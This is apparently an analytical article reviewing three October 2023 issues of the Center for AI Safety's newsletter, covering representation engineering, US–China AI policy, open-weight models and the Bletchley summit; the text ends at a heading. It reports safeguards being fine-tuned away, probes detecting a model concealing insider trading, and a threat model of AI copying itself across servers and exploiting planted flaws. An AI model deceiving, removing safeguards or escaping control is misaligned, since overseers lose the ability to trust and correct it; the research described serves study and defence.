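# The AI Safety Newsletter in October 2023: representation engineering, the Bletchley summit and Executive Order 14110

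## The three issues of October 2023 and their line of argument

The AI Safety Newsletter is a bulletin on artificial intelligence and its dangers. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that does research, trains newcomers to the field and campaigns for safety standards, has published it since April 2023. Issues 23, 24 and 25 came out in October 2023. That month, a Chinese standards body released numerical tests for chatbots, the US government tightened its limits on chip sales to China, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, and the British government prepared to host the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. CAIS reported all of this for lay readers and argued that competing companies and governments will not hold back voluntarily for long.

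Many of those readers would have known CAIS for the one-sentence statement it published on 30 May 2023, which ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two winners of the Turing Award in computing, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta had signed, and Meta was also the large American developer that let anyone download its language models. CAIS now counts more than 700 signatories on its home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*.

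On the forum LessWrong, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) says the *AI Safety Newsletter* requires no technical background and describes it as weekly, though the October 2023 issues came out about a fortnight apart. CAIS also posts the newsletter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it lists Aidan O'Gara and Dan Hendrycks, CAIS's director, as co-authors of all three issues, with Corin Katzke on issue 24. The newsletter is still running. In its archive, issue 81 is dated 15 September 2026 and issue 86 is dated 24 November, both by Laura Hiscott and Hendrycks.

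A language model is a program that predicts the next fragment of a text from what came before. It uses a neural network, a long series of simple calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. During training, a computer feeds the network a passage, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the real one, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers don't program the resulting abilities by hand, so they learn what a model can do largely by testing it. Red teaming is testing in which people try to make the model behave harmfully.

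Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can download and modify them. CAIS called these models "open source".

The contents of the three issues were as follows.

- The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #23*, of 4 October, began with OpenAI's products: a version of GPT-4 that accepts images and speech, which CAIS thought might be easier to attack than a text-only model, the image generator DALL·E 3, and a standing network of outside red teamers. It went on to the agreement that ended the Hollywood screenwriters' strike, to Anthropic's new funding and policies, and to CAIS's own paper on representation engineering.
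- The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #24*, of 18 October, covered China's draft standard, the American chip controls, an appeal by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison for talks with China, a review of possible international institutions, and the dispute over open-weight models.
- The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25*, of 31 October, dealt with Biden's executive order, the British summit and voluntary testing by companies. A paper by Bengio, Hinton and others, the fullest statement by scientists before the summit, got a one-line link and no discussion.

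The last of those dates conflicts with issue 25 itself, in which CAIS wrote, a day early, that the summit was opening "today". The summit opened on 1 November, but the forum's posting times for the *AI Safety Newsletter* (2023) put issue 25 at 19:24 UTC on 31 October. Those times look trustworthy, because CAIS's own page for *AI Safety Newsletter #23* (2023) agrees with the forum on 4 October for that issue. Miller (2023), in *AI Orders and Summits and Forums, Oh My!*, also dated 31 October, listed the summit among that week's events. Issue 25's first paragraph also misdates the White House's voluntary commitments from AI companies to June, although CAIS had reported them as news in issue 16, on 25 July.

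CAIS also had a stake in some of what it reported, which it did not hide but which readers should take into account. In issue 23 it wrote that representation engineering "could be a pivotal step" and that the method had achieved state-of-the-art results on a test of truthfulness. It named itself as the source of the paper but mentioned no limitations. In issue 25 it disclosed, in a line about job openings, that the Open Philanthropy foundation was one of its funders. The same issue covered a summit that Hendrycks was attending and a speech in which the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted CAIS's statement.

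### Competition against restraint

The argument about competition first appears in a note on Hollywood. The Writers Guild of America reached a deal after screenwriters had been on strike for 146 days. Under the agreement, studios cannot require writers to use AI, but writers may choose to. CAIS doubted that the choice would stay free. If AI helps writers produce better scripts faster, those who use it will win work from those who don't, and the others will take it up to stay employed, without anyone breaking the agreement. Eventually, AI might do all of the writing. CAIS acknowledged that workers, consumers and governments could slow this, but thought automation would be hard to avoid if it was more profitable than hiring people.

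This is thin evidence, since it rests on a deal about a week old and a chain of conjectures. It is still a clear model, but it has an awkward feature that CAIS did not address. The guild's agreement was already binding, yet on CAIS's account it might fail because it restrains the studios but not the competition between writers. So a binding rule works only if it also covers the people who would lose out by holding back.

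In the same issue CAIS applied the idea to AI companies. Anthropic had just published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a promise to tighten security and safeguards as its models became more dangerous. CAIS credited the policy with making an accidental catastrophe less likely, but it could do nothing about developers who built dangerous systems on purpose. The US Defense Department, the National Security Agency and the CIA had each announced AI initiatives in the preceding weeks. If models became capable of sophisticated cyberattacks and manipulation, CAIS wrote, countries might deliberately build and deploy them, "undercutting the value of corporate commitments". Amazon was also investing $1.25 billion in Anthropic, with an option to increase that to $4 billion. Although Amazon got no seat on the board, CAIS cited the deal as another case of economic competition driving AI development.

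By issue 25, six companies had published their safety policies at the request of the British government, and the G7 group of rich democracies had released a voluntary code of conduct. CAIS welcomed these commitments but called them "no substitute for binding legal requirements". It pointed out that a promise to assess a risk does not guarantee that the risk will fall to a tolerable level. It also said that even ideal testing would leave large dangers. Militaries might want dangerous systems, companies might automate so much work that wealth and power became concentrated in a few private hands, and people might gradually hand the most important decisions to machines.

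Binding law would solve only part of this problem. If it covered every American developer, caution would no longer put any of them at a commercial disadvantage to the others. It would do little to stop an army from getting a dangerous system, since the government enforcing the law would also be the customer, and it would do nothing about a rival state. If the military half of the argument is right, the most important rules are agreements between governments, which are much harder to get than statutes. CAIS's own evidence also shows that voluntary promises had some value, because a government's request led the six companies to put their policies in writing, where outsiders could compare them.

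Later events support the argument better than the Hollywood example did. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, reported that President Donald Trump had resisted calls to slow AI development because slowing down would help China catch up. His stated reason is the mechanism CAIS described. In June 2026, CAIS reported that Anthropic had proposed an industry-wide slowdown, which is what a company would ask for if it thought it would lose by slowing down alone.

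### China's draft standard, chips and the call for talks

Issue 24 took up the relation between the United States and China. China had recently issued rules on generative AI that oblige providers to respect intellectual property, avoid discrimination and uphold socialist values. Such duties are vague, and a Chinese standards body had now drafted tests to make them concrete. As CAIS summarised the draft, a provider must

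- sample its training data at random and confirm that at least 96% of it is acceptable, then filter out the remaining violations
- red-team the finished model with thousands of questions, of which it should refuse at least 95% of the unlawful ones and answer at least 95% of the lawful ones
- show that at least 90% of its answers on sensitive topics, such as personal information, discrimination and socialist values, are acceptable.

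CAIS cited this as an example of technically rigorous governance and contrasted it with the White House's AI Bill of Rights, which endorses "safety" and "privacy" without making clear what either would mean in practice. The praise is partly fair. The requirement to answer lawful questions is well designed, since a model that refused everything would otherwise pass. But the providers write the test questions themselves, and the thresholds are better suited to censorship than to preventing catastrophe. A model that refuses 95% of unlawful questions still answers one in twenty. If each rewording of a forbidden question had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried fourteen wordings would have slightly better than even odds of an answer. That may be tolerable when the question invites an insult to the state, but it would be poor protection against someone seeking instructions for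 a weapon. The standards committee kept these percentages in the final text it published in February 2024, and a national standard based on that text took effect in November 2025.

The American measure concerned hardware. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so both the speed of each chip and the speed of the links between chips matter. The export controls of October 2022 covered only chips that exceeded limits on both speeds. Nvidia, the leading designer, responded with chips for the Chinese market that stayed just under the limits. The revised rules of October 2023 no longer considered link speed, so high computing performance alone triggered the restrictions. CAIS wrote that Nvidia had sold $5 billion of the adapted chips. The Financial Times had reported that sum in August 2023 as orders, most of them for delivery in 2024, so the figure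 overstates what had reached China when CAIS wrote.

The controls have not settled into a stable policy. By 2026, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society was asking in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* whether Beijing would allow deliveries of Nvidia's H200, a chip far above the 2023 limits. She noted that American licences were only part of the issue. Washington then tightened its controls again. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to good relations that November.

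Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and Allison, a Harvard professor, wanted something closer to arms control. They argued that Washington and Moscow had both feared nuclear weapons in the hands of terrorists or domestic rogue actors, and that this shared fear made several agreements possible between enemies. They called on Biden and Xi Jinping to discuss AI privately and face to face, and then to set up an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists. They also supported an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors civilian nuclear programmes for misuse.

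In the same issue, CAIS gave reasons to be careful with that last idea. It summarised a review by the Legal Priorities Project, a research group, of seven jobs that a new international body might do: establish a scientific consensus, build a political one, coordinate national regulation, enforce standards, respond to emergencies, run joint research, or share out AI's benefits. The IAEA is the model for enforcement, but CAIS noted that nobody had shown AI to be enough like nuclear energy for the comparison to hold. The other models also have problems. For instance, scientists already understood climate change when governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but they don't yet understand AI risk as well.

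The leaders' conversation took place soon afterward, when Biden and Xi met in November 2023. *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* describes the talks that followed in Geneva in May 2024, where officials discussed how to prevent AI-driven accidents or worse. Those talks were the last before a two-year freeze, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The freeze began to lift only when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to set up a dialogue between their governments.

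Progress since then has been real but narrow. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Within the week, Trump and Xi agreed on a safety channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) noted that they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House had promised the new dialogue would meet by November. Bessent expected it to include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should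 always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported.

There is no sign yet of an agency with inspectors. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that at Shenzhen Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. The negotiators have also avoided the hardest subject, chip controls. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that these were not part of the September talks, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that they were still in dispute two months later. An alert channel doesn't require either side to give up a lead, which probably explains why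 it came first.

### The case against releasing model weights

Issue 24 ended with CAIS's most contested argument, which was about open-weight models. Meta had worked extensively to make Llama safe before releasing it, but anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune the safeguards away. CAIS cited a new paper in which researchers had done so and obtained harmful output, including advice on chemical weapons.

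CAIS then responded to programmers' long-held view that publishing source code makes software safer, because more people find the flaws and developers can fix them quickly. It accepted this for ordinary software but argued that attackers would use a published AI model to exploit weaknesses in society rather than flaws in the model itself, and nobody can repair those weaknesses in a week. Its example was a chatbot that helps someone build a biological weapon. AI might also speed up a vaccine and track the outbreak, but many people might refuse the vaccine, and millions could die even if the response was fast. CAIS concluded that AI helps the attacker more than the defender in that scenario, and that release would favour attackers because nobody can recall a published model.

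CAIS's own reporting weakened the first premise. It said that the same researchers had stripped the safeguards from OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 through the company's paid fine-tuning service, and that cleverly worded prompts can defeat a closed model's safeguards without any fine-tuning. A company that keeps its weights can still watch for misuse, close an account or withdraw a model. This control after release is a real difference between closed and open models, but a smaller one than the difference between safe and unsafe models.

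The best-known reply, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, appeared on the same day as issue 25. The signatories, who included Yann LeCun of Meta and many others, granted that bad actors can abuse open models. They answered that the same is true of proprietary models, that public access and scrutiny tend to make technology safer, and that tight control by a few companies is itself a danger. This last point should trouble CAIS, which in issue 25 named the concentration of power in private companies as one of the harms it feared. The appeal to scrutiny is less convincing, because outside researchers can find a fault in a published model but cannot make people who have already downloaded it install a repair.

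Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked a more precise question about marginal risk, meaning how much harm an open model adds to what people could already do with a search engine, a library or a closed model. An answer has to specify the threat, the existing risk and defences without open models, the evidence of added harm, and how easily society could defend against that harm. They judged that research at the time was insufficient to determine the marginal risk for either biological weapons or cyberattacks. CAIS's pandemic example doesn't establish it either, because it shows that a pandemic would be terrible and hard to stop but assumes that the chatbot makes one more likely.

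*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) provides some evidence on that missing step. In a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, help from AI models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This counts against the simplest version of CAIS's example, in which a chatbot enables an amateur to make a bioweapon. It suggests that the obstacle was a lack of practical laboratory skill, which text alone did little to remedy. The result does not show that open models are safe in general. The trial did not test trained biologists, who already have the practical skill, and models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. A trial of 153 people could also have missed a modest effect.

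Computer security offers support for both sides of the argument over open weights. In September 2026 CAIS reported that AI was assisting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, so misuse is no longer hypothetical. That alone does not count against open weights because, as CAIS had pointed out in issue 24, attackers can also misuse closed models. Hacking is also closer to CAIS's example of ordinary software, where defenders can repair the weakness, than to its example of a pandemic. But many organisations leave known flaws unrepaired for months or years. Cheap automated attacks make that habit much more harmful than it was with human hackers, and a software patch cannot change the habit across thousands of hospitals, councils and small firms.

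## Representation engineering: reading and steering concepts inside a model

Testing shows how a model answers chosen questions, but not why it gives those answers or whether it would behave the same way in untested situations. Interpretability research tries to fill that gap by examining the calculations inside a network, and Bengio, Hinton and others called for more of it later in October 2023. CAIS's own attempt was *Representation Engineering* (2023), the paper at the end of issue 23. In it, Zou, Phan and colleagues looked for concepts such as honesty inside language models and tried to change the models' behaviour through them.

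A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each layer of the model then computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's representation at that layer. Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, has 40 layers, and each representation contains 5,120 numbers.

In mechanistic interpretability, the better-known approach, researchers start from the bottom, tracing what single neurons respond to and how neurons connect into circuits that do a small job. Zou and colleagues objected that this takes a lot of manual work and doubted that circuits could fully explain a network even in principle, since some networks still work after entire layers are removed. They preferred to start from the top, choosing a concept and looking for a pattern across the whole list of numbers. They compared this to psychology, which people usually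 study at its own level even though one could in principle derive it from neurotransmitters. Their approach is much quicker, but finding a pattern that tracks honesty doesn't explain how the model computes it.

### Earlier work and the dispute over novelty

Researchers had known for a decade that directions in representations can carry meaning. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues showed that arithmetic on word vectors could complete analogies between words. Burns and colleagues (2022) found directions that correspond to truth in language models without labelling any statement as true or false. They searched for a direction that gave a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to about 100%, and penalised the trivial answer of 50% for both.

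Li and colleagues (2023) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal numbers as input. They used the probes to find the parts of the model that best predicted whether a statement was true, then shifted those parts in the truthful direction while the model wrote. The Center for AI Safety covered this work in its technical newsletter and noted the drawback that the more truthful models were more likely to refuse to answer.

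Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, steered a model using only two prompts. They ran it on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the internal numbers for "Hate" from those for "Love", and added the resulting vector while the model continued a different text. The model then continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. A similar vector for weddings made the small model GPT-2 XL mention them more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% without it.

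CAIS told its newsletter readers that its paper "introduces a new approach", but in the paper itself Zou and colleagues described an emerging area and credited all of this earlier work. They said they differed from Turner's group by combining experiments on reading and control, and by training changes into a model. Turner and colleagues wrote in a later revision that representation engineering "followed our work". CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, posting on the forum as Dan H, defended the broader name, arguing that representations include a model's weights as well as its activations, the numbers it computes while running. Hendrycks had himself complained earlier that the first write-up by Turner's group compared its work too little with existing research.

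Turner's group has the better claim to having introduced the basic technique of adding the difference between two prompts. CAIS and its collaborators contributed a more careful way to find directions, a training method and a far wider range of tests. Most people in the field no longer care about the distinction, and the forum post *An Introduction to Representation Engineering* treats the two names as synonyms.

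### Reading a concept

For a concept such as truthfulness, the researchers put a question and an answer into a fixed template that ends where the model would have to state how truthful the answer is. They record the representation at the last token, because it has to contain whatever the model will use to predict its reply. They repeat this for a handful of examples and group them into pairs.

Next they subtract one representation in each pair from the other, which cancels much of what the two have in common, such as the wording of the template. They scale the differences to the same length and apply principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. That direction, the first principal component, is the reading vector v. Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough.

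To score a new text x, they take the dot product of v and the representation that the model M computes for x, written Rep(M, x)·v. They multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. The further the representation extends along v, the higher the score.

For a behaviour such as honesty, the researchers instruct the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person, give it the same statement in both cases, and collect its representations at every token of the response. The resulting vector distinguished the two instructions in more than 90% of the examples held back for testing.

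Zou and colleagues called the procedure unsupervised because it finds the direction without labels. Principal component analysis finds a line but doesn't determine which end means "true", so they still needed a small labelled set to choose the sign and the best layer. With so few examples and thousands of dimensions, the largest difference in a sample can also be superficial. They reported that a small fraction of runs did much worse than average for this reason.

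### Changing the representation

Once the researchers have a vector for a concept, they can steer the model with very little arithmetic. They stop the calculation at a chosen layer, replace the representation R with a changed version, and run the remaining layers on it. A real representation has thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the operations. Let v = (1, 0), so the first number measures the concept and the second measures everything else.

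| Operation | Formula | Result for R = (3, 4) | Result for R = (−3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | R + v | (4, 4) | (−2, 4) |
| Subtraction | R − v | (2, 4) | (−4, 4) |
| Sign-dependent change | R + sign(R·v)v | (4, 4) | (−4, 4) |
| Projection | R − (R·v/‖v‖²)v | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |

Addition pushes every input the same way. The sign-dependent version strengthens whichever tendency is already there, which is useful for making the model respond more sharply to a difference instead of adding the concept to every input. Projection removes the concept. For R = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the dot product is 3 and the squared length of v is 1, so projection subtracts 3 × (1, 0) and leaves (0, 4). Dividing by ‖v‖² makes the length of v irrelevant. With v = (2, 0), the dot product is 6 and the squared length is 4, and the result is still (0, 4). In practice, researchers multiply v by a coefficient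 to set the strength of an addition or subtraction.

A fixed vector ignores the input, so Zou and colleagues also used contrast vectors, computed afresh for each question. They ran the question once with a request for a truthful answer and once with a request for an untruthful one, then added a fraction of the difference between the two representations. Because changing one layer alters all the later ones, they started from the earliest layer and recomputed the difference at each layer. This is close to applying Turner's method separately to every input, and it more than triples the computation per answer.

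Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA) avoids that extra computation by training the change into the weights. The researchers freeze the original model and attach small matrices to it. For each training text, they compute a target by adding a multiple of the contrast vector to the original representation, then adjust the matrices until the adapted model's representations come close to the target. The target can also include a reading vector, but they left it out in the honesty experiment. Training took 40 to 80 steps on ordinary instructions unrelated to the test. *Representation Tuning*, a 2024 workshop paper, describes a similar result. Adding vectors to Llama 2 13B made it either more or less honest, and fine-tuning the vectors into the model had much the same effect.

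### Truthfulness tests and text games

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Zou and colleagues used the multiple-choice version, in which standard scoring takes the answer the model assigns the highest probability. On Llama 2 chat models of three sizes, they compared this with their own methods and with prompting the model to rate the truthfulness of each answer in words. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

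| Method | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scoring | 31.0 | 35.9 | 29.9 |
| Prompted rating | 32.2 | 50.3 | 59.2 |
| Reading, range over three sets of examples | 55.0–58.9 | 49.6–54.2 | 65.9–69.8 |
| Control with a version of Turner's method | 33.7 | 38.8 | not reported |
| Control with the reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 | not reported |
| Control with contrast vectors | 47.9 | 54.0 | not reported |
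| Control with LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 | not reported |

Averaged over the three models, reading raised accuracy from 32.3% to between 56.8% and 60.7%, depending on the examples. The prompted rating is the fairer comparison because it also targets truthfulness directly but needs no access to the model's internals. It averaged 47.2%, so the gain over it is 10 to 14 points rather than 24 to 28. The smallest model accounts for about two-thirds or more of that smaller gain. For the 13B model, reading with one set of examples gave 49.6%, slightly below the prompted rating's 50.3%.

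The paper's headline gain of 18.1 points came from steering the 13B model with contrast vectors, which raised its score from 35.9% to 54.0%. The reading vector alone added only 6.5 points for the 13B model and 3.1 for the 7B model. The two strongest forms of control, contrast vectors and LoRRA, didn't use the reading vector. Readers of issue 23 were unlikely to guess this, because CAIS presented control as tweaking the thought processes that reading had uncovered.

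The gap between standard scoring and reading shows that a model can contain information about what is true without that information determining its answer. Zou and colleagues went further than this evidence supports, taking the gap as a sign that models knowingly give false answers, which they called dishonesty. Standard scoring favours likely text, and popular misconceptions are likely because people write them so often. Whether the model is "dishonest" depends on claims about belief and intent that the experiment did not test.

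Later research from CAIS weakened the case for TruthfulQA as a safety benchmark. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), whose team included several of the same researchers, examined whether tests of AI safety measure anything besides general ability. It combined twelve ordinary benchmarks into a single capability score and compared this with safety scores across dozens of models. Among chat models, TruthfulQA had a rank correlation of 81.2% with capability and 83.1% with training compute. For comparison, the paper cited a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American admissions tests meant to measure the same thing.

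This makes "more honest" a doubtful description of the 18.1-point gain, though the gain is still real because it came from changing one model, not from swapping it for a more capable one. LoRRA training for honesty also improved the 13B model's accuracy on ordinary science questions, which have no popular false answer, so part of what the researchers amplified was probably just correctness.

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark is a better test of behaviour. It puts a model into text adventures and measures how often it seeks power or acts immorally while pursuing its goals. A player who picks actions at random scores 100 on both measures. Zou and colleagues used LoRRA to make the models more moral and less power-seeking, and averaged the results over 30 games. The 7B model's power score fell from 106.2 to 100.0, the same as random play, and its immorality score fell from 100.2 to 93.5, while its reward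 for achieving goals barely changed, from 19.5 to 19.4. The 13B model's scores fell by similar or smaller amounts, and its reward rose a little.

These improvements are small, but they are harder to attribute to general ability, because Ren and colleagues found that more capable chat models tended to behave worse on MACHIAVELLI, with a correlation of −49.9% between capability and good conduct. CAIS's summary in issue 23, that the method can guide agents "to avoid immoral or power-seeking behaviors", suggests a much larger effect than a reduction of about 6%.

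### The snapshot of what a model "is thinking"

In issue 23, the Center for AI Safety described reading as "like taking a snapshot of what the AI is thinking". It used even bolder language on *Representation Engineering*, its web page about the paper, which it headed "Reading the minds of LLMs". In the paper's appendix on existential risk, Zou and colleagues also wrote of reading and controlling an AI's "mind". They said they now had traction on models that pretend to be well-behaved until they are powerful enough to stop pretending, though none of their experiments involved such a model.

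Zou and colleagues were much more careful in the main text, where they stated that reading alone shows only a correlation between a direction and a concept. To show that the direction affects behaviour, researchers have to change it and see whether the behaviour changes. To show that the model needs the direction, they have to remove it and see whether performance drops. To show that the direction is sufficient, they have to remove the concept, put the direction back and see whether performance recovers.

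One experiment in the paper compared five ways of finding a direction for how pleasant a situation is. Logistic regression, a common method for training classifiers, gave the most accurate readings, yet strengthening or suppressing its direction barely changed the text the model wrote. A snapshot made with that direction would therefore have shown something the model hardly used.

The detectors reacted to topics as well as intentions. The researchers built a lie detector by adding up dishonesty scores across the middle 20 layers of a model. It gave high scores to lies, but also to a passage in which the model said that lying about a grade might be tempting and then argued for honesty. Their immorality detector also responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. They conceded that this may mean the indicator "does not reliably track intent, if one exists". CAIS left out of issue 23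 the caveat lay readers most needed, because a monitor that can't distinguish planning a crime from mentioning one will raise many false alarms.

### Later tests of reading and steering

Reading has held up better than steering. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes partly on honest and dishonest instructions like those CAIS had used. They tested the probes on Llama 3.3 70B in more realistic situations, such as one in which the model concealed insider trading. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary chats, their probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

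That is a much more demanding test than the CAIS paper's, and the result is impressive. The researchers still judged it insufficient as a robust defence, and the arithmetic supports them. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, the probe would catch nearly all of the 100 deceptive responses in a million, but it would also flag about 10,000 non-deceptive ones.

Steering has done less well against simple alternatives. In 2025 Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, a benchmark that tests whether a method can make a model work a given concept into its answers while still following instructions and writing fluently. On a scale from 0 to 2, asking for the concept in the prompt averaged about 0.9, and LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, about 0.6. The CAIS paper's reading vectors scored just over 0.1. In a separate test of detecting concepts, methods that read representations did best. The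 steering result doesn't settle whether steering is useful for safety, where the worry is that a model might not do what its prompt asks, but anyone who proposes steering now has to explain why prompting wouldn't be enough.

Sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break a representation down into thousands of separate features, had performed especially poorly on AxBench. The newest result, from *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), is that these features can steer almost as well as LoRA if researchers use supervised data to choose and label them. Jørgensen and Hansen called this a partial rebuttal, which is fair, since LoRA itself had trailed prompting on the original benchmark.

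Reliability is a more serious problem than average strength. In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan and colleagues found that the same vector could work well on one input and have the opposite effect on another. For some concepts, this reversal occurred on close to half of the inputs, and some vectors stopped working after reasonable changes to the prompt. The average scores in the CAIS paper can't show such failures. A 2025 survey by Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, still listed reliability, robustness in unfamiliar situations and preserving general ability among the field's unsolved problems.

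Part of the explanation may be geometric. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles, and pushing the representation along one direction also moves it along others. The forum post *Open Challenges in Representation Engineering* lists this interference among the method's weaknesses, along with the possibility that some directions are statistical artefacts that the model never uses. The two-dimensional example above leaves out this interference, since adding v doesn't change the second number.

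The most promising uses have moved from steering a finished model to shaping it during training. In 2024, researchers at the Center for AI Safety developed "circuit breakers", which train a model to disrupt its own harmful representations. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #38* reported that they cut harmful outputs from Llama 3 8B by 87%.

Anthropic's work on persona vectors, by Chen and colleagues (2025), follows the CAIS method more closely. The researchers contrasted responses that displayed a trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up, with responses that did not, and took the difference between the average representations. When they fine-tuned models on flawed data, the shift along a trait's vector predicted how strongly the trait would appear afterwards, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. Subtracting the vector after fine-tuning suppressed the trait but damaged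 the model's general ability. Adding the vector during fine-tuning worked better. Because the vector already pushed the model toward the trait, training built less of the trait into the weights, and the model kept more of its ability once the researchers removed the vector.

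## The scientists' proposals and the preparations for the Bletchley summit

On 24 October 2023, eight days before the summit, 24 researchers published the paper that CAIS linked to but did not discuss in issue 25. They included three Turing Award winners (Bengio, Hinton and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, began with how fast AI was improving. In 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten, and four years later models were writing software. Companies had enough cash to make their largest training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger, and AI was already helping to program its successors. The researchers saw no fundamental reason for progress to stop at the human level. They concluded that governments must take seriously the possibility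 that AI would outperform people in many critical domains "within this decade or the next". This claim is weaker than a forecast because it requires only that the outcome be likely enough to justify preparing for it.

They next argued that nobody knew how to align such systems, or make them reliably act on complex human values. Someone might give an AI harmful goals on purpose, or a careful developer might do so by accident. An AI that could act on its own might then win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself across servers as computer worms do, and exploit flaws it had written into other software. This was the most speculative part of the argument, and the researchers admitted that they had seen some of these failures only in theoretical models.

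The scientists warned that AI might also gain control without any plotting, because companies and armies that pay people to check an AI's decisions may lose to rivals that don't. CAIS made the same argument. Finally, the scientists wrote that governments lacked the institutions to prevent misuse of AI or enforce safe practice, although they had built such institutions for medicines, finance and nuclear energy.

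The paper's premises about competition and institutions support most of the regulation it proposes, and a reader can accept them while doubting that machines will acquire dangerous goals. The case for the strongest powers the researchers wanted, to license or halt development, depends much more on the fear of losing control of AI.

### What the scientists asked for

Their main demands were these.

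- Large technology companies and public funders should spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.
- Regulators should require developers to register models and report incidents, protect whistleblowers, and monitor the use of supercomputers.
- Regulators should have access to advanced models before release, to test for abilities such as self-replication, hacking or helping people make pandemic pathogens.
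- Developers and owners of frontier models should be liable for harm that they could have foreseen and prevented.
- Governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, pause it, and require security that can withstand state hackers.
- Until laws arrive, companies should publish if-then commitments.

TIME noted that the proposals were not new, since they closely matched the most popular policies in a survey of experts that May. They were newsworthy because of who had signed them. Two of the four Chinese co-authors, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi, sat on an expert committee of China's science ministry, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*.

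Chinese and Western scientists who met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, that month also asked for one-third. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) records that they wanted registration to cover open-source copies of powerful models, and wanted any system that crossed a red line to be shut down immediately. Six people, including Bengio and Yao, signed both documents, so the second is only partly independent support for the first.

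The one-third demand is hard to check because it included neither a duty to disclose spending nor a strict definition of safety research. The researchers later cited an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety, but the share of publications is a poor measure of how much companies spend. Much of the work the researchers listed, such as making models behave predictably in new situations, also improves products, so a company could approach one-third partly by relabelling work it would have done anyway.

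Some developers and commentators raised a different objection to licensing, telling policymakers that it would favour large companies, which can bear the regulatory burden. Bengio told TIME that this was a "completely false argument", because the burden would fall only on companies developing the largest and most capable models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and another co-author, called it "utter nonsense on stilts" to suggest that big firms were cynically using regulation to shut out small ones. He said that sandwich shops face more rules than AI companies, yet tens of thousands of cafés and restaurants open every year.

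Bengio's answer works for start-ups that build small models, but one trying to catch up with the leaders would need a licence just as it became a serious competitor. Russell's comparison is weaker, because a café can meet hygiene rules at a modest and known cost, while an AI developer would have to satisfy a regulator about a system whose abilities nobody can fully predict. A better defence is that frontier models already require billion-dollar supercomputers, so a licence would add fairly little to the existing barrier to entry.

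### The 2024 version

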